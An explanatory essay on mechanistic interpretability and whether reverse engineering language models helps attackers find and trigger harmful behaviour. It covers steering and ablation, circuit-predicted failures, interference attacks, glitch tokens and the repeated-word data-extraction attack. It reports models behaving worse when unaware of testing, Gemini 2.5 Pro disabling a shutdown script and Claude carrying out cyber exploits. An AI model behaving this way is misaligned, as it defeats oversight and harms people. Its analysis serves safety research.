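# Reverse engineering language models, and whether it helps attackers find and trigger harmful behaviour

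## What reverse engineering a language model means, and what an attacker would need from it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which nobody writes by hand. Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts them little by little until the program predicts the next piece of text well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the finished numbers compute, and why they yield one answer and not another, by studying the network's internal parts and how those parts cause its behaviour. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ambitious version of this aim as reading a network "the way we read a computer program". This is why the work is called reverse engineering, the programmer's term for working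 out what a compiled program does when the source code is missing.

This work began before it had its current name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces it through Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 made pictures of what the layers of an image-recognition network respond to. They found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of meaningful features joined into circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one task. Researchers then turned to language models, and by mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

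Much of this research is motivated by safety, but the same knowledge could help someone who wants a model to misbehave. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 review, lists misuse among the field's core challenges because circuit analysis "could facilitate jailbreaking". (A jailbreak is an input or a change that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.) The review lists this as evidence, although it describes a possibility rather than an actual case. Barez and colleagues similarly complain that many studies rely on the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested that assumption. Testing either claim requires some idea of what can be found inside a model and what an attacker could gain from finding it.

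### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers with a fixed length *d*, several thousand in a large model. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

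Each layer makes two additions. Write *h* for the stream as it enters the layer. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Nothing in these formulas overwrites the stream. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus a sum of everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far, and a researcher can take that sum apart and ask what each term contributed. Without this additive form it would be hard to know where to begin.

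Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has many parallel heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token. It multiplies the query and key entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the token's stream. In this way, a head might copy the subject of a sentence to the place where the verb is due.

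The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time and is made up of neurons. In the original design, each neuron multiplies the stream by its own input weights, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. It then scales its output vector by that result and adds it to the stream. Researchers have found that much of a model's retrieval of facts happens in the MLPs.

After the last layer, another matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. The model produces both refusals and dangerous instructions this way, so whatever separates the two must show up somewhere in the streams.

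### Features, directions and superposition

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are units of meaning that a model represents internally, usually as directions. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text, and a direction is a vector in the space of activations. If φ is a direction of length one for French text, then φ·h measures how strongly "French" is present in the activation *h*, and adding a multiple of φ to *h* should push the output towards French. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this idea, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak form, in which only some do. Linear methods succeed often enough to support the weak form, but the strong form has known counterexamples, including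 algorithms that networks carry out through non-linear steps.

Superposition, the leading account of why neurons look muddled, is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they must overlap. For example, three features in two dimensions can be placed 120 degrees apart, which gives any two of their unit vectors a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error. If the second and third are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, half its true value. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together. Thousands of dimensions have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the errors are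 smaller.

Overlap between features makes a model harder to read in two ways. First, a push along one feature's direction also disturbs the features that overlap with it. Second, as Turner and colleagues explain, even a perfect list of features would leave the connections hard to read, because features that never occur together in real text can still have a large weight between them, which appears to serve a function but doesn't. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

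### Reading a model and intervening on it

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property of a text. A researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the activation h for each text at some layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the sign of w·h + b separates the two groups. If the probe classifies new texts well, the information is present at that layer, but this does not show that the model uses it there. For example, activations may still encode the language of a text at layers that are only doing arithmetic on the numbers in it, and a probe would detect the language at those layers.

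Learning what causes a behaviour requires changing something and observing the effect. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening. A probe alone doesn't meet this standard, but manipulating the direction it finds can provide causal evidence if the behaviour changes as a result.

Ablation means removing a component or direction to see what changes. The researcher sets a head's output to zero or to its average, or subtracts the component along a direction φ from each activation h, leaving h − (φ·h)φ. If the behaviour disappears and the model's other abilities stay intact, the behaviour depended on that part, at least on the texts tested. If nothing changes, the part may still normally contribute to the behaviour, because other components can compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair.

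Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copies a single activation from the first run into the second. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the relevant information. Repeating this at every location in the network shows where the model carries that information. This takes many experiments, and according to the 2026 review, their number grows with the square of the number of components. Researchers can also use approximations of patching, or attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another for a single prompt.

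Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while the model runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used steering when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a direction for being under evaluation. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%.

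That is causal evidence, which no probe could supply, but it is not conclusive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that several other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was under test, but did not bring out the bad behaviour. So if a direction changes what a model writes about a topic, that is weak evidence that it controls what the model does. A steering vector can also have side effects, which makes it hard to show that the recovered behaviour was there all along.

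Ablation, patching and steering all presuppose a candidate. Sparse autoencoders are a way to get candidates without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here *b* is a fixed bias vector, each *d* is a dictionary vector, and each *f* is a strength of zero or more. In the basic design, each feature has a reading vector *e* and a constant *c*, and its strength is max(0, e·x + c). Training rewards a close match and penalises the use of many features at once.

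Take an activation of three numbers, x = (2.0, 2.5, 0.4), with bias b = (0.1, 0.1, 0) and a dictionary of five vectors. Suppose that three of the five strengths are zero, that the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) has strength 3, and that (0, 0, 1) has strength 0.5. Then

(0.1, 0.1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.9, 2.5, 0.5)

which misses *x* by (0.1, 0, −0.1). A person or another model now looks through the texts on which the stronger feature is active and gives it a name. The name is a guess, to be checked by intervention like any other. Real dictionaries run to thousands or millions of entries, of which few are active at a time: nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, counted about 10 to 20 per token in one set of transcoders, close relatives of the autoencoder, trained on the small model GPT-2.

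The part that the sum misses matters more than the example suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer tools don't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. They have released the code and trained versions for popular open models, which anyone can use.

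### What an attacker would need

An attacker who hopes to exploit reverse engineering has to find a harmful behaviour, confirm what causes it, trigger it, and do all of this with fewer resources than someone who never looks inside the model. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

An attacker may not need interpretability to find a harmful behaviour. One who wants a model to answer a forbidden question already knows which behaviour to look for, and can collect requests that the model answers and requests that it refuses. Google DeepMind's team similarly concluded from its own work that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset works better when there is a clear thing to study. Discovery tools should help an attacker most when the behaviour is unknown, as with a backdoor, which is behaviour planted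 in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Confirming the cause is the step an attacker can most easily skip, because a prompt can trigger harmful behaviour even if the attacker doesn't know why it works. Knowing the cause can help the attacker narrow the search, by choosing which of many correlated signals to pursue, or predict a failure that nobody has yet observed.

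How an attacker can trigger a behaviour depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can see and change its internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as customers of a public chat service do. Anyone can download, inspect and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker with the weights and the hardware to run them can ablate a direction or steer along it directly. This changes only the attacker's own copy, not other people's copies or the company's service.

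An attacker who can trigger harmful behaviour with text alone can target more models, because the text can go through a public interface to a model whose weights the attacker has never seen. But it is harder to use internal knowledge to find such a text than to change the activations directly. An attacker who has the weights can add any vector to the residual stream, while a text can produce only the activations that some sequence of tokens leads to. Knowing which direction matters does not reveal which sequence, if any, moves the model along it, so the attacker still has to search over possible texts. Interpretability may or may not help guide that search.

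A mixed strategy is to study an open-weight model and try the resulting text on a closed one, which works only if both models share the weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another, and the 2026 review leaves it to future research whether universal circuits, meaning the same circuits in different models, exist. If the text does work on both models, that proves they share a vulnerability, but not necessarily a mechanism.

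Most claims about attackers are weakest on the resources that reverse engineering requires. They should compare it with what an attacker could do anyway, which is to write prompts by hand, let a program search for them, or, given the weights, train the model further on harmful examples. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of practical uses, reports that tracing causes in fine detail takes prohibitive resources above about 100 billion parameters. Simple methods are often good enough. When Google DeepMind's team wanted to know why its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and reworded the prompt to say that shutdown did. The model then always complied, and the researchers never had to examine its internals. An attacker can use the same simple methods,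 so an attack that uses internals shows a gain from interpretability only when someone has also measured how well the attack works without them.

### How far the decomposition has got

No one can yet fully reverse engineer a large language model. The survey by Barez and colleagues, from November 2026, gives several reasons. An analysis may identify one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the identified pathway is sufficient on its own. Many features that autoencoders extract may play no causal role. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours that worry people span many tokens. Locating a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it. The survey lists false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's dangers, along with malicious use.

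*Locate, Steer, and Improve* raises another problem, which more computing power would not solve. Describing a model's activity with a small set of clean components makes it readable, but may leave out parts of the real mechanism that are spread thinly over many places.

These gaps are a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model contains nothing dangerous, because that requires nearly full coverage. An attacker needs much less. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had a very incomplete picture of the model, but they could change its behaviour using one direction.

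In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that over the previous year it had moved from complete reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, partly because it was disappointed with its results. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged that it had made slow progress by tuning how closely they reproduced activations, a measure nobody knew how to interpret. When it turned to practical tasks, probes built on autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted that they would. Results on making models forget things were also poor. The approximation error of dictionary methods showed "no signs of going away". Self-repair made causal tests harder to interpret, and models had begun to use long reasoning and outside tools, which most existing techniques handle badly.

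Another, more hopeful reason was that newer models showed behaviour worth explaining, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers could check a method against a real problem. The team now works on such problems, tries the simplest method first, and regards full reverse engineering as one bet among several. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the statement objected that asking researchers to produce useful results within ten years steers them away from the open-ended curiosity behind important discoveries.

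Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons have more to do with urgency than with failure. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that rely on reading a model's text may therefore catch less, which makes white-box monitoring more urgent. Claude and other systems have also carried out unwanted actions, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators want to know what was happening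 inside the models when they acted. The team still does basic science at several levels of abstraction.

While the two laboratories were scaling back their goals, Goodfire, an interpretability company, was expanding its own. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models can be understood as they are. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main function, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on the threshold for "one thing" and describes the essay as a working hypothesis. A companion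 paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons are sparse, fit short descriptions and have predictable activity.

If this holds up, it makes models easier for everyone to inspect, since nobody would need to train a second network to read the first. Understanding what a neuron represents would not by itself give an attacker a working prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to carry over to the laboratories' own models, but regrets that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to those models, whose architectures are not public.

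## Small circuits whose failures were predicted from their parts

The most direct way to show that understanding a model helps someone break it is to work out a mechanism, use it to predict which inputs will make the model fail, and test them. A few research groups have done this, on harmless tasks and mostly in small models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) established this approach with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

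### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Before the softmax, the right name's score was on average 3.56 higher. Softmax exponentiates scores, so a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

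Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching. They took one head's output from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the original run, but only along one route to a later component. If the gap between Mary and John shrank, that route mattered.

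The resulting circuit has 26 heads, including three main groups. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. (Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route.) S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for subject, act at the final word, "to". They read this position from the second "John" and pass it into the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which makes those heads attend less to John. The Name Mover Heads also act at the final word. They attend to the earlier names, now mostly to Mary, and copy the names they attend to into the output.

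When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the gap between the names kept 87% of its size. The circuit did worse on harder tests. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model differ most, they found cases where the difference was almost as large as the original gap. Removing all the Name Mover Heads from the model reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

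### Repeating the other name

If the model identifies the wrong name because it appears twice, repeating the right name too should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day". As a control, they added the same sentences with John's name instead.

| Sentences | Average score gap in favour of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
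|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control matters because any added sentence might have distracted such a small model. Adding a sentence with one name made errors about 33 times as common, while adding one with the other name made them slightly rarer, as the account of duplicate detection implies. But Wang and colleagues concede that the failing sentences are simple enough to find without knowing the circuit.

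The prediction was also only partly right. Taken literally, the procedure would discard both names and leave nothing to output, but the model still preferred the right name about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested similar sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* and found an average gap of 2.12, which gives the right name about 89% of the two names' combined probability. With three mentions of Mary and two of John, the model still favoured Mary.

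Surprisingly, the isolated circuit did better than the whole model on these sentences, with gaps of 2.72 and 3.17 compared with the model's 2.12 and 1.23. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. Averaging out the rest of the model had also cut the paths by which a repeated "Mary" could reach the duplicate detectors, so the circuit registered only John as a duplicate. In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head split its attention between the two repeated names. The original circuit therefore lacked the connections through which these sentences lowered the full model's performance. When Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added names.

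An attacker would care that the account was good enough for choosing an input to try, but not for predicting how often it would work.

### Failures that the circuit did not predict

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, asked where the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They combined 1,000 ordinary sentences with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which is zero when they agree. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. These are failures of the explanation, and the model itself may answer such sentences correctly. A published circuit for another task, completing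 a range of years with a later year, held up better, with a worst case of 5.31.

Ordinary testing has since found a weakness unrelated to repeated names. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences covering eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Their scoring was stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, since they counted anything except the right name as a failure. Some of the errors may therefore be continuations such as "the keys to the house".

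Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked inside the model, but what they found was misleading. Of 24,576 features in a sparse autoencoder, the one that best separated failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys", and it was about 56 times as active on failures. When they removed it, accuracy on the sentences about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. It should have risen if the model was failing because it confused door keys with encryption keys. In four new samples of sentences, a different feature separated failures from successes best each time, although the model still failed on keys at least 75% of the time. A classifier on the raw activations predicted failure just as well as one on the top hundred features. Grouping the results by object was enough to find the weakness.

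### An average that can be diluted

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a sharper prediction by building a model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One test task was closing a list, where a flat list needs one closing bracket and a nested list needs two.

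The circuit works by averaging. One attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is in effect the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A later head compares this share with a threshold and makes the model write a double bracket if it is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its two brackets give only 0.05, and we should expect the model to close it as if it were flat. We should expect the opposite mistake if a comment before a flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket.

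Both predicted failures occurred. The error on long lists varied with the strength of the depth signal inside the model, and it also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which nobody had reverse engineered. This is better evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict failures than the repeated-names case, because the explanation specifies how the signal should shrink as the list grows. It also shows that studying a more transparent model can reveal a weakness in another one. Still, a tester who tried increasingly long lists would have found the same error.

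The method is unlikely to scale directly to the largest models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to be as capable as frontier models.

### Acronyms, with the search first

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) measured how well GPT-2 small predicted the third letter of a three-letter acronym when given the three words and the first two letters, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

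They patched each head with activations from a run with a different third word to find which heads were responsible. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 mattered most (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its initial. Head 9.9 is also one of the Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues found, so the same copying head seems to be used in both tasks.

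The researchers found the failing inputs by automatic search rather than deriving them from this account. The search replaced the third word until it had collected 1,000 acronyms that the model got wrong. It was guided by gradients, which measure how the model's error changes as its input changes. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among these acronyms as in the original data, and words beginning with S about three times. The researchers then calculated how much each head added to the score of the right letter. On the A words, all three heads lowered that score. Head 10.10 lowered it much more than the others and raised the score of Q. The S words gave the same result.

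So the search found the failures, and interpretability explained them afterwards. An attacker who wanted only a wrong answer could have stopped after the search. The explanation is more useful to someone who wants to repair the model, though dividing a score among heads does not prove that correcting head 10.10 would fix the answers. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo leave repairs to later work.

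### Features that add up to one that is absent

A more general idea is to look for weaknesses in the geometry of a model's features. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so active features produce false readings of absent ones. If feature *i* has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, the false reading for an absent feature *t* is the sum of aᵢ(fᵢ · fₜ) over the active features.

Suppose a model represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, so activating one neighbour of an absent feature at strength 1 gives the absent feature a reading of 0.309. Activating both neighbours gives it 2 × 0.309 = 0.618, and their sum points exactly along its direction. The two neighbours are 144 degrees apart and partly cancel, which leaves each with a reading of only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. If the next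 layer ignores readings below 0.4, it handles a single neighbour correctly, but when both are active it detects the absent feature and misses the two active ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that training can teach a model to set such thresholds. They work only while the total interference stays small, as it may on ordinary data, but an adversary can choose combinations that make it large. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that, as superposition formed, small artificial models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also acknowledged that some good theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*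 (2025) uses the idea to offer an explanation of established gradient-based attacks, but doesn't introduce a new one.

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a study for the security company NCC Group, Wilkinson and Anley tried to design inputs from the geometry alone. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with two branches. One branch had 128 dimensions for its features, more than it needed, while the other compressed the same features through two dimensions. On normal digits, the compressed branch was only slightly less accurate, at 94.34% compared with 95.81%.

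When they plotted the features in the two-dimensional space, those for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. They predicted that the squeezed branch would classify an image combining a 3 and a 0 as a 5, and it did. The other branch, which received the same features without the squeeze, did not make this error, which links it to interference. A rough drawing made by eye also produced the error, with no gradient search. Knowing the geometry made a search unnecessary, but the model's makers had forced the squeezed branch into two dimensions to make the effect strong.

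For real language models, Wilkinson and Anley only measured how much feature directions overlap, using one published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2. For the average feature, the closest other direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49, and the 27th closest had 0.25. If four features each had a similarity of 0.25 to a fifth feature and were active at strength 1, they would together produce a full-strength reading of the fifth. But features may point in similar directions because their concepts are related, and an input that activates four close relatives of a concept may really be about that concept. Wilkinson and Anley did not separate this kind of overlap from accidental overlap.

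Wilkinson and Anley did not attack a language model either. To do so, an attacker would need a map of the features and a text that activates the chosen ones at the same layer. In a transformer, the attention heads would also have to bring features from different words together in one residual stream. Wilkinson and Anley leave open how anyone could make attention do this for combinations that do not normally occur.

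### Larger models and unseen inputs

At least one prediction of this kind has succeeded in a commercial model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in activation space, and certain attention heads help estimate how close the end of the line is.

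The fuller account in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, also examines what else the counting heads do. In records of changes to computer code, heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to a pair of at signs instead. The researchers then inserted the same two characters into ordinary prose, keeping the line length unchanged. The heads attended to them there too, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had been at 79%. For comparison, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely continuation, but a few, mostly from programming, severely disrupted the prediction. The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

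This prediction from a mechanism succeeded in a far more capable model than GPT-2 small. But finding such failures without knowing the mechanism can take little effort. The comparison turned up several other disruptive pairs, and anyone who could see the model's output probabilities could have run it. Knowing the mechanism gave a reason to try inserted characters in the first place.

Another test of understanding is whether a known mechanism can predict success or failure on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on five tasks with Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their best method copies the activations that should hold a key intermediate result, such as which of two names to output, from the new input into runs on inputs that the model is known to handle correctly.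 It then checks whether the answers change as the mechanism predicts. If they don't, the model is probably not using the mechanism on the new input, and its answer is suspect.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On the names task in another language, the mechanism-based method scored 0.997, against 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It came first in eight of ten tests on altered inputs. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know only a small part of the mechanism, it did no better than confidence.

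The method is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. It is used to assess an existing input by running the model on it. An attacker who can run the model can read the answer directly, while a defender may not know whether the answer is right. The method also doesn't help an attacker find new inputs to try, as the accounts of repeated names and diluted averages did.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a contest that comes closer to what an attacker would want. Entrants get an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a reasoning model has solved, and predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in a specified way. In the organisers' first trials, a probe on the model's activations was correct about 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence about 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Neither method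 uses a known mechanism. The organisers have already produced altered problems that mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2, by writing each solution as a short program and varying the inputs.

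## Rare tokens and endlessly repeated words that make models misbehave

Two flaws in commercial models could do more harm than a wrong name or a missing bracket, and a user could trigger either with text alone. Glitch tokens are strings that rarely appeared in a model's training text, and they can make the model write nonsense, insults or the wrong word. Researchers came across them while examining token embeddings. Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly made it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. Researchers found this second flaw by typing prompts, and others traced the underlying fault inside open-weight models more than a year later.

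### How a vocabulary comes to contain unused tokens

A tokenizer splits text using a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 32,000 to 262,000 entries. Each entry has its own embedding, the vector that starts the residual stream. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. The shorter units stay in the vocabulary after each merge.

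*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes two main ways a vocabulary ends up with useless tokens. One is that the text sample used to build the vocabulary differs from the text that later trains the model. A username that appears very often on one website can get its own token, and if the developers then leave that website out of the training data, the model never trains on the token. Even a single document can produce such tokens. StarCoder2, a family of code models whose makers published their data, has several tokens that come from one file illustrating how long a Java variable name can be, and others from one list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

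Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has one entry for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome". The tokenizer uses the longer entry wherever the full name occurs, so it rarely uses the shorter one.

In most models, an input embedding gains information about its token only when that token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its vector carries no information about the string the token represents, but the model still uses that vector when a user types the string.

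### The first glitch tokens

Cooper (then publishing as Rumbelow) and Watkins first documented the effect in 2023, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found it by accident while grouping token embeddings by similarity. Strange strings kept appearing near the centres of the groups, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which looked like a username. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat such strings, it often failed.

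One string reliably led the model to insult Watkins. Many of the strings also made GPT-3's answers vary at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the program always picks the most probable token and so should give the same answer every time. OpenAI had never released GPT-3's weights, but GPT-3 used the same vocabulary as the open-weight GPT-2, so strings that looked suspicious in an open model were worth trying on GPT-3.

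### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this accident into a procedure, with an indicator for each of two common designs.

Most models have separate matrices for reading tokens and for scoring possible next tokens, and in these the indicator is the length of the input embedding. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one at every training step. If that number is 0.99999, an embedding that gets no other updates shrinks to about 0.7% of its original length after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay on unused tokens, the embedding stays near its starting length, which is usually also small.

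Other models use one matrix for both jobs, so the length is less informative, and Land and Bartolo look at direction instead. A model scores token *i* by the dot product of its vector Eᵢ with the final state *h* of the residual stream. Whenever the token is not the right answer, training subtracts a multiple of pᵢh from Eᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave it. A token that is never the right answer gets only subtractions, so all such tokens drift the same way. Land and Bartolo take some entries that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, average their vectors to get *u*, and compute the cosine distance of every other token from it:

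Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (|Eᵢ| |u|)

The distance is 0 for a vector that points the same way as *u* and 1 for a vector at right angles to it. Tokens with a small distance are suspects.

Neither indicator proves that a token causes trouble, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make any normal token a very likely continuation. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. They found such tokens in all 24 open-weight models they tested. Typically they confirmed 5 to 50% of the candidates, or 0.1 to 1% of the whole vocabulary, but the models varied widely.

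| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 6.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |

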